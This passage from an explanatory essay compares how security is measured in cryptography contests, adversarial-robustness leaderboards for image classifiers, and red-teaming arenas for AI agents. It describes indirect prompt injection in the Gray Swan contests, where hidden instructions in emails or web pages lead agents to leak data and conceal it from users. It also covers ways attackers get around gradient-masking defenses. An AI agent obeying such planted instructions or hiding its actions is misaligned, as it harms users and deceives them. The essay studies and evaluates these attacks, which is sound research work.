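| TII-213 | 6 hours 45 minutes | server with 28 virtual processors |
| TII-240 | 3 minutes 6 seconds | 12-core laptop |
| TII-246 | 3 minutes 11 seconds | 12-core laptop |
| TII-252 | 6 minutes 15 seconds | 12-core laptop |

At 4 billion cycles per second on each core, six and a quarter minutes on the laptop comes to about 2^44 processor cycles. The label would suggest 2^252 operations. It comes from multiplying three numbers:

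- The key contains a polynomial of degree 11 whose coefficients come from a set of 1,024 elements, which gives about 2^106.5 possibilities.
- It also uses 1,008 of the same 1,024 elements, and there are about 2^115.6 ways to choose them.
- Testing one candidate takes about 1,008³ operations, or 2^29.9.

This is the work needed to try every key, which is only an upper limit on the work an attack requires. An attacker who only wanted to read a message could have ignored the key. McEliece encryption adds deliberate errors to each message, 11 in this case, and an old method of guessing error-free positions would need only about 2^36 guesses.

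Saarinen's attack recovers the key. It extends an earlier attack by Hemmert and came out of experiments with AI models. For the problems solved on the laptop, the public key yields a small space of matrices in which the useful ones lie along ten secret directions. The program uses linear algebra to find the hidden structure that determines those directions, instead of searching for them.

The method works on these problems because their polynomials have a low degree. Classic McEliece, the version proposed for real use, has a degree of at least 64, and Saarinen says most recent attacks of this general type would take more than 2^256 operations against it. TII varied the sizes partly to encourage research on different cases, and it succeeded. But someone who read the labels as work factors would have thought TII-252 was far safer than TII-129, although TII-252 was much easier to break.

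### The WhibOx contests

The WhibOx contests concern white-box cryptography, which tries to hide a key inside a program that the attacker possesses. Payment apps and video players may need this because they use keys on devices their makers don't control. Anyone could submit a program that used a hidden key, within limits on size and speed, without explaining how it worked, and anyone could download the submitted programs and try to extract their keys.

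The first three editions accompanied CHES, an annual conference on cryptographic hardware and embedded systems:

| Edition | Programs had to perform | Entries | Unbroken at the end | Longest survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES encryption | 94 | 0 | 28 days |
| 2019 | AES encryption | 27 | 3 | to the end of the contest |
| 2021 | ECDSA signatures | 97 | 0 | less than 2 days |

In 2017 only 13 of the programs lasted more than a day. Alex Biryukov and Aleksei Udovenko wrote the one that lasted longest. Only one team broke it, made up of Louis Goubin, Pascal Paillier, Matthieu Rivain and Junwei Wang. They removed layers of disguise from the code, reduced it to a circuit of simple logic operations, and used linear algebra on the circuit's intermediate values to recover the key. In 2020 Goubin, Rivain and Wang published attacks on the three programs that survived the second edition.

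The scoring resembled Schechter's rising reward, with points in place of money. A program earned more points the longer it stayed unbroken, and whoever broke it received points according to its score at that moment. This gave people a reason to attack the surviving programs, but the survival times don't measure how much work it took to break them. The 28 days include time when attackers were working on easier targets or not working at all. A shorter time can also mean that attackers had better tools. The 2021 figure isn't comparable with the earlier ones because the programs performed a different task.

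The WhibOx programs all implemented AES, and attackers could find a program's key without breaking the cipher itself. They could watch each step of the computation, change a value partway through and run the program again, which gave them many ways to find the key that a cryptanalyst studying AES doesn't have. Machine learning contests are closer to WhibOx than to the AES competition in this respect, especially when attackers get a classifier's weights. They also involve many quickly built targets that have had little earlier study. WhibOx does at least have an unambiguous test of success, which is whether the attacker submits the right key.

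## What have open challenges and RobustBench shown about image classifiers?

Contests on image classifiers also have a clear test of success. Attackers submit altered pictures, and a short program checks that every change is within the limit and counts how many pictures the classifier still labels correctly. The result is a percentage, whereas a WhibOx program was either broken or not. A classifier's accuracy can fall by a fraction of a point at a time for years, or drop to almost nothing after one new attack. Both have happened many times, and researchers needed several years to learn how to predict which would happen to a given classifier.

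### The MNIST and CIFAR-10 challenges

In June 2017 Aleksander Madry's group at MIT invited anyone to attack a network that reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small gray pictures. Attackers could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, *mnist challenge*, 2017). In July the group added a second network, for a collection of small color photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and let attackers change each pixel by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255 (*cifar10 challenge*, 2017).

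Both networks had gone through adversarial training. The designers attack the network while it is learning and teach it the right labels for the altered pictures. They used an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start at the picture itself or at a random point within the permitted range around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse.
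3. Move each color value by a small fixed step in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Move any value that has left the permitted range back to its edge, and return to step 2.

Each round replaces the picture x with Π(x + α · sign ∇L(x, y)), where L is the loss, y is the correct label, α is the step size, and Π moves the result back into the permitted range.

The organizers published the training code and network design but kept the weights secret at first. They also published a SHA-256 fingerprint of the weights file, so that anyone could later check that the network had not been swapped. Each network was therefore a frozen target, one that does not change while people attack it.

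Without the weights, an attacker could use the published code to train a similar network, alter pictures to fool that one, and hope they would also fool the original. Between June and September 2017, attacks without the weights lowered the MNIST network's accuracy from 96.08% to 92.76%.

The organizers released the MNIST weights in October and the CIFAR-10 weights in December. The best listed attack without the weights had left the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy at 63.39%, and plain PGD with the weights reduced it to 47.04%. About 16 points of the earlier score had therefore come from keeping the weights secret, and under Kerckhoffs's principle those points should not count toward the network's robustness.

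| Attack with the weights | MNIST network | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| One step along the gradient | 96.36% | 54.92% |
| PGD from one starting point | 92.52% | 47.04% |
| PGD from many random starting points | 89.62% (50 starts) | 45.21% (10 starts) |
| Best listed attack | 88.00% (August 2021) | 44.71% (August 2018) |

The organizers ran the first three MNIST attacks in November 2017. Over the next four years, outsiders submitted twelve better ones, which together lowered the score by 1.62 percentage points, or 162 of the 10,000 test digits. The first of the twelve lowered it by 0.77 points and the last by 0.04. Before those submissions, running PGD from 50 random starting positions had already lowered the score by 2.90 points. The organizers stopped accepting submissions in May 2022.

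In the first eight months, attacks lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack by 2.33 percentage points, of which 1.83 came from running an attack from ten random starting points. Later attacks lowered it only slightly further. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) report in *RobustBench* that the best and third-best attacks on that challenge's leaderboard were only 0.07 points apart.

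So many attacks arrived at nearly the same number that it is probably close to the truth. Most of them followed the gradient, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than if they had used different methods. But Francesco Croce's Square Attack uses only the network's outputs, so its result of 88.25% on MNIST, a quarter of a point from the best, is better evidence than another variant of PGD would have been.

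Still, the organizers' own attacks made one network misclassify more than one in ten digits and the other more than half of the photographs. Over years of further work, attacks succeeded on few of the remaining images.

### Defenses that collapsed

Most other defenses from the same period did much worse. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine that ICLR, a leading conference, had accepted that year. Seven relied on spoiling the gradient that standard attacks follow, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partially. Madry's adversarial training was one of the two defenses that held up.

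Designers responded by testing their defenses with adaptive attacks. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Madry took 13 recent defenses whose designers had tried this, and got around all 13. Most of the defended classifiers ended up no more accurate under attack than undefended ones. The four had chosen instructive cases, so 13 out of 13 is not a failure rate for the field. Seven out of nine is a better estimate of that rate, and it is higher than the 48% that Bernstein found for the post-quantum submissions. The classifiers also failed within months of publication, while some of the post-quantum schemes took years to break.

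A defense's published score was therefore very weak evidence of robustness unless someone other than its designers had attacked the defense. Some scores didn't hold up even under a standard attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with the same automatic attacks, lists four defenses from 2019 and 2020 whose robust accuracy is between 0% and 1.35%. Two of these had appeared at leading conferences.

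### The contest with no limit on the attacker

Even the classifiers that held up did so only against small changes to each pixel, and a real attacker has other options. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest in which the attacker could submit any picture and the classifier had to tell birds from bicycles. They chose this task because people can do it reliably and ordinary networks can do it perfectly when nobody is attacking.

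The rules were stricter than those of any earlier contest for classifiers:

- Defenders had to publish the trained network and all its code. The network could answer "bird" or "bicycle" or abstain, but on a private set of ordinary pictures it could abstain at most 20% of the time and had to get the rest right.
- Attackers could submit up to ten pictures a day. A picture counted only if every human judge agreed that it obviously showed a bird or a bicycle.
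- A single confident mistake broke the defense.
- A review board would pick promising defenses and put a small prize on breaking each one. The first to survive 90 days after that would win half of the total prize pool. The organizers left the size of the pool for later.

This was the closest anyone in the field came to the standard cryptographers apply to a cipher. A defense that was right 99.9% of the time got no partial credit, and attackers knew everything about the defense. The limit of ten pictures a day mattered little, since attackers could run the network on their own machines and submit only the pictures that worked.

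The organizers wanted someone to beat three fixed attacks before they opened the contest. One made small pixel changes without using the gradient, one rotated and shifted the picture, and one looked for the smallest change that would alter the classifier's answer. Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* reproduces the results, which show how much a score depends on the permitted changes. In a simpler version with two kinds of MNIST digits, a network trained with Madry's method got 0% of the rotated and shifted digits right.

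An undefended network classifying birds and bicycles had 1.6% accuracy against the small pixel changes. An entry from January 2019 had at least 95% accuracy against all three attacks, and in December 2019 Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted one that had 100%. Brown and colleagues had warned that this stage would attract "uninteresting defenses" fitted to the three known attacks, so they wanted the open contest to follow.

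The contest apparently never launched. In April 2020 the organizers wrote that they were checking Qin and Uesato's entry and preparing to launch. The project's public files last changed on September 17, 2020, and Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples* still gave that date in December 2025. The files record no launch, no defense with a prize on it and no payment. The 90-day prize is unclaimed, apparently because nobody had the chance to win it.

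### How AutoAttack scores a classifier

The organizers of another 2018 contest observed in *Adversarial Vision Challenge* that most attacks on classifiers fail because of trivial side effects such as a spoiled gradient. They argued that, as in cryptography, the real test of a model is an attack designed against that particular model. But such attacks take experts a lot of time. An earlier website, RobustML, published designers' claims and relied on volunteers to refute them. Croce and colleagues found that volunteers didn't do so often enough to keep the site up to date.

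They therefore built RobustBench around an attack that needs no expert. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls it the most widely used standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness. The maintainers run the fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack against every entry, with full access to the weights, and run each attack only on the pictures that the earlier ones failed to break:

1. The first attack is PGD with a step size that adjusts itself. Badly chosen step sizes had made many classifiers look more robust than they were.
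2. The second is the same method with a different loss. Some classifiers give the right label such a high score that the usual loss barely changes and its gradient rounds to zero. The replacement looks at (z_y − z_other) / (z_1 − z_3), where z_y is the score of the right label, z_other the highest score among the wrong labels, and z_1 and z_3 the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by a thousand leaves this ratio unchanged, so a classifier can't hide behind large numbers.
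3. The third, called FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label and then checks whether that change is within the limit. PGD, by contrast, looks for the most damaging change inside the limit.
4. The fourth is the Square Attack. It changes random square patches of the picture, keeps the changes that help, and never uses a gradient. It can therefore expose classifiers that only spoil the gradient.

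An image counts toward robust accuracy only if the classifier labels it correctly to begin with and all four attacks in AutoAttack fail. The attacks need no tuning for each classifier, so designers can't raise their scores by choosing weak settings. Croce and colleagues report that AutoAttack lowered almost all the scores designers had originally published.

The maintainers exclude three kinds of classifier on which a fixed attack is unreliable. The first has a gradient that is zero almost everywhere, for instance because it rounds the input to a few levels. The second behaves randomly, so the same picture can get different labels on different runs and the gradient becomes noisy. The third solves an optimization problem each time it labels a picture, and computing a gradient through all the steps is difficult or takes a great deal of computation. Such defenses have often made attacks harder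 to run without making the classifier much more robust.

Croce and colleagues concede that these exclusions could bias the leaderboard. Randomness can be useful, and some methods for proving robustness depend on it. The researchers decided that a reliable score mattered more than accepting every design. NIST also restricted entries to the AES competition, but it specified what a cipher had to do and let designers choose how. RobustBench excludes some designs because its attack can't test them properly, so the leaderboard doesn't show whether those designs are robust.

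### The flag and the second column

AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of some classifiers that satisfy all the rules. Croce and colleagues found one in a 2020 defense called k-winners-take-all, in which each layer of the network passes on only its largest values. Its designers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, but more than ten points of the drop came from the Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients and ran after the attacks that do. An attacker who can see the gradient should do at least as well as one who can't, so this suggested that the gradient was misleading. The maintainers ran the Square Attack again from 30 random starts instead of one, and robust accuracy fell to 7.40%. Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to 0.16% on a different network with the same defense.

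Because of this case, AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever the Square Attack lowers the score more than 0.2 points below the gradient-based attacks' result. The leaderboard flags such entries as potentially unreliable, and the maintainers ask for tailored attacks on them.

Anyone who has a better attack can report it through a form on the project's website. The maintainers list the lower figure in a separate column, "best known robust accuracy", which also determines the ranking. This figure can only fall, like the amount of computation needed for the best known attack on a cipher. Designers who want to add a classifier must publish a paper and share the weights with the maintainers, who repeat the evaluation.

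### How many scores fell, and by how much

The main CIFAR-10 table, with the 8/255 limit, had 99 rows in April 2026, including one for an ordinary classifier with no defense. In 16 rows, the best known score is lower than AutoAttack's. Eleven of these differ by 0.01 to 0.13 points, because the designers had run an extra attack of their own and reported the result. A twelfth, MixedNUTS, lost 0.37 points to its designers' adaptive version of AutoAttack. The other four lost much more:

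| Defense | AutoAttack score | Best known score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, added to the current leader | 75.28% | 73.10% | 2.18 |
| MeanSparse, added to another 2023 classifier | 72.08% | 68.94% | 3.14 |
| Neural differential equation, added to a 2021 classifier | 71.28% | 64.20% | 7.08 |
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | 11.10 |

The first three defenses each add a component to a classifier that is also on the leaderboard, so scores with and without the component can be compared. The leader scores 73.71% without MeanSparse and at most 73.10% with it. The second classifier scores 71.07% without MeanSparse and at most 68.94% with it. The 2021 classifier scores 66.56% alone and at most 64.20% with the extra component. Under AutoAttack, the three additions had appeared to raise scores by between one and five points, but the later attacks eliminated all of these gains.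 The comparison is slightly unfair because nobody has reported attacks tailored to the three original classifiers, though those classifiers lack the component that was obstructing the gradient.

The attacks that exposed them were fairly simple. MeanSparse removes small variations in the values inside the network, so small changes there have no effect and the gradient vanishes. Attackers get around this by computing the gradient as if the component were absent or replaced by a smooth approximation. For the 2021 classifier, they computed altered pictures on the original classifier and used them against the version with the extra component.

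AutoAttack's warning appears on the two entries with the largest losses but on neither MeanSparse entry. One of the MeanSparse entries would lead the table today if entries were judged on AutoAttack alone. A fixed public test has this weakness whether or not designers intend to exploit it, because they know which four attacks their classifier must withstand and can keep adjusting it until it does. Shannon made nearly the same complaint about ciphers built to resist the known methods.

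The remaining 82 defended classifiers have no reported score below AutoAttack's. The leaderboard doesn't list failed attempts, so a reader can't tell how many experts, if any, have attacked a given entry. Rival teams in the AES competition had a strong reason to attack each other's ciphers, but a researcher who lowers somebody else's RobustBench score by two points gets little recognition.

Even so, the evidence for most of these scores is respectable. Nearly all the high-ranking classifiers use adversarial training, and the networks trained this way in Madry's challenges lost only about two points over years of attacks. When someone tried stronger attacks on entries of this type, as with the eleven small corrections, the scores hardly changed. The large drops came from classifiers with an added or unusual component. A better attack would probably lower the score of a plain adversarially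 trained classifier by a point or two.

### The present leaders

| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), larger network | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse (2024) | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), smaller network | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| Classifier from Madry's 2017 paper | 87.14% | 44.04% |
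| Ordinary classifier | 94.78% | 0.0% |

The highest known score has risen by almost 30 points since Madry's paper. Designers raised it mainly by using larger networks and more training images, and the current leader trained on 300 million synthetic ones. When Croce and colleagues published a revised version of their paper in 2021, the top entry scored 66.56%. It now ranks eleventh.

No entry in the table is newer than 2024. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, who built the top-ranked model, estimated that robust accuracy would level off at around 90% no matter how much compute was used for training. They showed people some of the altered pictures that had fooled their network, and some no longer matched their labels. Changing every color value by 8 can alter what a picture of 32 by 32 pixels appears to show, so a score of 100% is probably not even desirable at this limit.

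Robust classifiers are also less accurate on ordinary pictures. The leading one is only 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the undefended classifier in the table, but *VanillaBench* finds a larger gap on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

### Why 70% robust accuracy is not a work factor

Suppose a classifier has 70% robust accuracy and an attacker can choose which picture to use. AutoAttack succeeds on 30% of pictures, so the attacker needs to try 1/0.3, or about 3.3, pictures on average. That is about 2^1.7, or 1.7 bits. The chance that at least one of ten pictures works is 97%.

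Against the current leader, an attacker needs to try an average of 3.8 pictures, or 1.9 bits. This average includes the 6.3% of pictures that the leader mislabels even without an attack. If the attacker wants a picture that the leader would otherwise label correctly, the average rises to 4.7 pictures, or 2.2 bits. Progress since 2017 has raised the attacker's work from about 1.8 pictures to about four.

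Each attempt also takes little time. The project's instructions, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *RobustBench*, include a test of a 2019 classifier whose full benchmark score is 59.53%. A reduced version of AutoAttack, with only the first two attacks, runs on 50 pictures in 17 seconds and makes the classifier mislabel 20 of the 46 it had labeled correctly.

An attacker who has the weights can do all this in private and present only the picture that works, so the defender never sees the failed attempts. Keeping the weights secret gives limited protection, because Croce and colleagues found that pictures altered to fool one robust classifier often fool another, and they offer more than 80 robust classifiers for download. They also found that accuracy under attack varies a lot between classes and is particularly low for deer. An attacker who can choose the class as well as the picture needs even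 fewer tries.

If the attacker instead has to use one particular picture, AutoAttack will fail in seven cases out of ten, and the score can't be used to predict whether further attacks on that picture would succeed. There may be no adversarial example within the limit, one that a slightly better attack would find in a minute, or one that is extremely hard to find. Only the last case resembles a key search, because cryptographers can assume that the right key exists and ask how long it takes to find, whereas nobody knows whether a picture that has survived AutoAttack has an adversarial example within the limit.

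The leaderboard includes a small network with a proof that it labels 32.24% of test pictures correctly under any permitted change. It labels 32.64% correctly under AutoAttack, so a stronger attack could fool it on at most about 40 more of the 10,000 pictures. But it labels only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly. The top-ranked network has no such proof for any of the 7,371 pictures it still labels correctly under attack.

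Computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for very simple networks, so probably no fast method works for every network and picture. This result from complexity theory doesn't imply that networks are hard to attack, because an attacker only has to find one altered picture that the network misclassifies.

A score also holds only for the stated limit. The project's instructions include a test of an ordinary classifier and three robust ones on 1,000 pictures with heavy simulated fog. The ordinary one labels 74.4% correctly, and the robust ones between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of damage, including noise and blur. But Croce and colleagues say that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in real use, where attackers aren't limited to changes of 8 per color value.

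### AI agents as adaptive attackers

Tailored attacks are scarce because experts have to write them, and language models may change that. In 2023 Carlini broke AI-Guardian, a defense published at a leading security conference, by coming up with the attack himself and instructing GPT-4 to write all the code.

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could break defenses without an expert's help. They gave an agent, a language model that can write and run programs by itself, the description and code of a defense. The agent had to alter pictures, within the limit, so that the defended classifier got them wrong. The test used 24 defenses written as teaching exercises and 47 from research papers.

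One agent broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the research defenses. Another, using a different model, broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the research defenses. Success on tidy exercises is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent can break the real code of published defenses.

Carlini and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of working with real research code, which is longer and messier than exercise code. An agent's failure to break a defense is therefore weak evidence of robustness. The defense can survive because its code is hard to run, much as SIKE survived in CryptanalysisBench.

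These figures date from early 2025, before the models that attacked HAWK and seven-round AES. Today's agents would very likely do better. If agents become good enough, the RobustBench maintainers could use them to run an adaptive attack on all 98 defended classifiers instead of waiting for volunteers. They could also publish the failed attacks, along with the computing time and money spent on each entry. However, the amount spent on a failed attack, even if large, would not show how much a successful one would cost.

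## What do jailbreak arenas measure?

Nobody has built an equivalent of AutoAttack for chatbots. An attack on an image can follow the gradient in tiny steps, but text changes a word at a time, and changing one word can alter the reply unpredictably. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) calls gradient attacks on language models unreliable and says that skilled people using trial and error routinely do better than automated methods. Much of the public evidence about language models therefore comes from arenas, in which hundreds or thousands of people attack many models and the organizers log every attempt.

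### How an arena works

The largest arenas run on the website of Gray Swan, a security company. In its recent contests, attackers target agents that use tools, such as an email account or an online shop. An attacker can type to the agent directly or hide instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Security researchers call the second method indirect prompt injection. Each scenario gives the agent an ordinary task and specifies a harmful action the attacker must get it to take, for instance disclosing another patient's medical records.

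Gray Swan gives the models false names so that participants can't choose targets by reputation. Participants see each reply immediately and can retry as often as they like. Automated judges decide whether an attack succeeded, and in 2025 participants could appeal to experts at the UK AI Security Institute or its American counterpart. That year the prize money depended mostly on the number of successful attacks, with extra rewards for early and fast ones. Earlier contests include HackAPrompt (2023) and Microsoft's *LLMail-Inject* (2025), in which people attacked an email assistant.

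### The 2025 agent competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Gray Swan contest that ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. It covered 22 models and 44 scenarios, which the organizers released in four waves. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. The organizers paid $171,800 in prizes, or about $2.80 per successful attempt. Participants broke every model in every type of scenario it faced.

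The success rate was 3.4% per attempt, but Zou and colleagues measure it per user session and report an average of 12.7%. The session rate is presumably higher because a session can contain several attempts. Hidden instructions succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct messages.

After the contest, the organizers chose 4,700 of the successful attacks as a benchmark and ran them on 19 models. A single attack was enough in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. For most models, ten attacks were enough in nearly every scenario. Two models that had not been in the contest did no better.

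Anthropic has since stopped reporting this benchmark because its models had scored at or near the best possible result for several releases. The models may have improved a great deal in the year or so that developers had to work on them, but a fixed set of attacks from early 2025 can't show how a model would do against people attacking it now.

### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues show how misleading fixed attacks can be. They tested GPT-5 Mini, alone and with seven added defenses, against a well-known standard attack, which never worked. An automated search that adjusted its attacks to the model's replies succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases. In all, they attacked 12 published defenses, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and raised the rate above 90% for most of them.

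They also held a contest for people, with more than 500 participants, ten models and five defenses. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense. The search and the contest overlapped on 29 scenarios, each of which combined a model with a defense:

| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best participant among those who tried all 29 | 75% |
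| Automated search, up to 800 queries per scenario | 69% |

The comparison favors people because the first row counts a scenario as broken if anyone succeeded, while the search had only one run at each scenario, with no restarts. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios, and the search beat two of them. The result shows that a crowd finds attacks that one run of a 2025 program misses, but it is little evidence that an individual person is better than a program. When the search succeeded, it usually needed few queries, with a median between 13 and 110 depending on the model and defense.

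The contest also shows how much a success rate depends on who is attacking. For each defense, the organizers set the same task with and without it, on six models. In 17 of these 30 comparisons, attacks succeeded more often with the defense in place. With one filter, for instance, the rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. The defenses are unlikely to have made the models weaker in so many cases. People who had already solved the undefended version may have reused what they had learned, or more skilled people may have tried the defended one. The log doesn't make it possible to separate these effects from the effect of the defense.

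### The 2026 results

The largest arena results published in 2026 come from a three-week Gray Swan contest on indirect prompt injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. The $40,000 in prizes works out to about $4.60 per successful attempt. The rules were stricter than in 2025, because for an attack to count in most scenarios, the agent's final answer to the user also had to conceal what the agent had done. A program checked the agent's actions, and a language model graded its answer.

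Participants broke all 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate, 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, 8.5% of about 19,600. Participants broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted and Opus in 13 of them. On average, a break took about 200 attempts against Opus (7.6 bits) and about 12 against Gemini (3.6 bits). These averages include beginners' attempts. A known break is also easy to repeat. When the organizers reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had come from, the attacks worked again at least half the time.

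For every model, the number of breaks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Attackers evidently weren't running out of ways to succeed, but they were not necessarily finding new weaknesses, because the organizers discarded only exact duplicates and someone could score repeatedly by changing a few words. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks covered 21 scenarios and nine models. Four people supplied all the attacks in the four groups with the widest reach.

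The contest has since become a recurring event. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the arena and a public Gray Swan bounty among the outside tests of the company's new model.

### Success at k attempts

Real attackers can usually try more than once, so some developers report success at k attempts, the share of attack goals reached within k attempts. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, all k would fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the success rate would be 1 − (1 − p)^k.

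Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a safety report published with the model in July 2026, gives rates for one and 15 attempts on a newer Gray Swan benchmark. That benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks from the arena. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for an older model over a longer series of attempts on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark.

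| Model | Rate at one attempt | k | Rate at k if independent | Reported rate at k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The formula's prediction is too high every time, and rounding doesn't explain the gaps. For Opus 5, the formula would still predict more than 2.2% for any true single-attempt rate between 0.15% and 0.25%.

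The main reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. If an attempt in scenario i succeeds with chance pᵢ, the true rate after k attempts is 1 minus the average of (1 − pᵢ)^k. This can't exceed 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the average of the chances. Extra attempts add little in a scenario that has already been broken, or in one that almost never is.

Another test in the Opus 5 system card shows this clustering directly. Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, made 200 attempts at each of 14 tasks in which the model operated a computer. With extended reasoning on, Shade succeeded in 0.54% of the attempts, or about 15 out of 2,800. If the attempts had been independent, one would expect successes in about nine of the 14 tasks. Instead, all the successes were in one task, where Shade succeeded about once in every 13 attempts. It failed in all 2,600 attempts at the other 13 tasks.

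The average of 0.54% therefore doesn't describe any of the tasks. An attacker who can choose the task would pick the weak one, and one who needs a different task can't tell from the average whether more attempts would help.

The GPT-5.6 Sol figures leave the same question open. Suppose that each attempt has a 14% chance of success in 22% of the scenarios and no chance in the rest. The overall success rate would then be about 3.1% after one attempt and 20% after 15, as reported, but it would level off at 22%. If attempts in the remaining scenarios instead had a small chance of success, the rate would keep rising. The published figures stop at 15 attempts, and only longer runs could distinguish the two cases.

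The benchmark figures also assume an attacker who picks from a fixed stock of attacks. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better, with later attempts more likely to succeed than the first. The Opus 5 benchmark doesn't account for this, though Shade does adapt.

VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* compared the documents of four companies in 2026 and found that only Anthropic showed how attackers' success rate rises with repeated attempts. OpenAI reports average success rates instead. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) puts the average for hidden instructions at 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An average like that could mean a small risk everywhere or a large one in a few places, as the Shade test shows.

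### How arenas compare with cryptanalysis

An arena's log is more useful than cryptographers' records because it includes failed attempts, which makes it possible to estimate how often attacks succeed. If n independent attempts all fail, for example, one can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3/n.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) discusses a small public challenge from June 2026 in which all 6,000 attempts failed. By this rule, the success rate of similar attempts would be below 0.05%. Willison says that the failures don't guarantee anything about an attacker with a more sophisticated approach. He is right, because the rule applies only to further attempts by similar people using similar methods, and SIKE would have passed a test like this until the week it was broken.

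The results are also weaker evidence about any single scenario. Participants never broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios. If they spread their 12,000 attempts evenly, each scenario received about 324, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.9% on the attack success rate in an unbroken scenario. That limit is higher than the model's average rate of 0.5%, so a scenario that nobody broke was not necessarily safe.

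Arenas are also short. One Gray Swan contest lasted a month and the other three weeks, whereas cryptanalysts had nine months for the AES finalists alone, and developers sometimes have people attack a single safeguard for thousands of hours. At the $250 an hour used earlier for expert time, the $40,000 in prizes would pay for 160 hours, or about 12 for each model. Participants clearly worked longer than that, since 272,000 attempts would take about 750 hours even at ten seconds each. But the organizers didn't publish hours, and many participants were not experts, so the log doesn't show how much skilled work went into the attacks, which a cryptographer would want to know.

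Paying for each break also draws participants toward easy targets. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model in the 2026 results, received over 60% more attempts than Opus 4.5, the strongest. An arena participant may earn more by switching to a weaker model, whereas a cryptanalyst gains most by attacking the design that has resisted everyone else.

Participants can't see the models' weights, so they have less information than Kerckhoffs's principle would give them. But the 2026 contest also gave them advantages a real attacker wouldn't have. They could read the agent's conversation up to the point of attack, they knew exactly which action they had to cause, and the organizers asked developers to switch off their additional filters. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the success rates they measured are an upper bound on how often a single-turn attack would succeed. That holds for people of similar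 skill who know less, but better attackers could succeed more often, so the rates are not a true upper bound. They also don't give a lower bound on the work an attacker would have to do.

The most serious difference is that the target keeps changing. AES has been the same cipher since before it became a standard, so each year of failed attacks adds to the same record. Anthropic published its system card for Opus 4.8 on May 28, 2026, and replaced the model with Opus 5 in July. When Opus 5 came out, the company was still setting up the public bounty on it. Gray Swan also gives each developer the attacks that worked on its models. This helps improve the next model, but that model starts with no record of its own.

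### Can the rankings be trusted?

Many of these problems affect all the models in a contest, so a comparison between models should be more reliable than any single rate. The 2026 results support this. Between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's attack success rate and the number of people who attacked it. The models' ranking stayed largely the same throughout.

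The organizers also reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. This asymmetry suggests that the ranking reflects more than where participants spent their time. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by CAISI, the NIST center that helped with the analysis, recommends such comparisons to help users choose a model.

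Smaller differences are less reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last in the contest, but in the rerun, attacks succeeded against it 45% of the time, compared with 53% for Qwen3 VL and 51% for Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. Much of its poor contest result came from tasks in which it operated a computer, where 16.2% of attacks succeeded. A model that joins late can also look worse than it is because participants already know which attacks work, as Zou and colleagues warn about OpenAI's o3.

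Other tests can even reverse the order:

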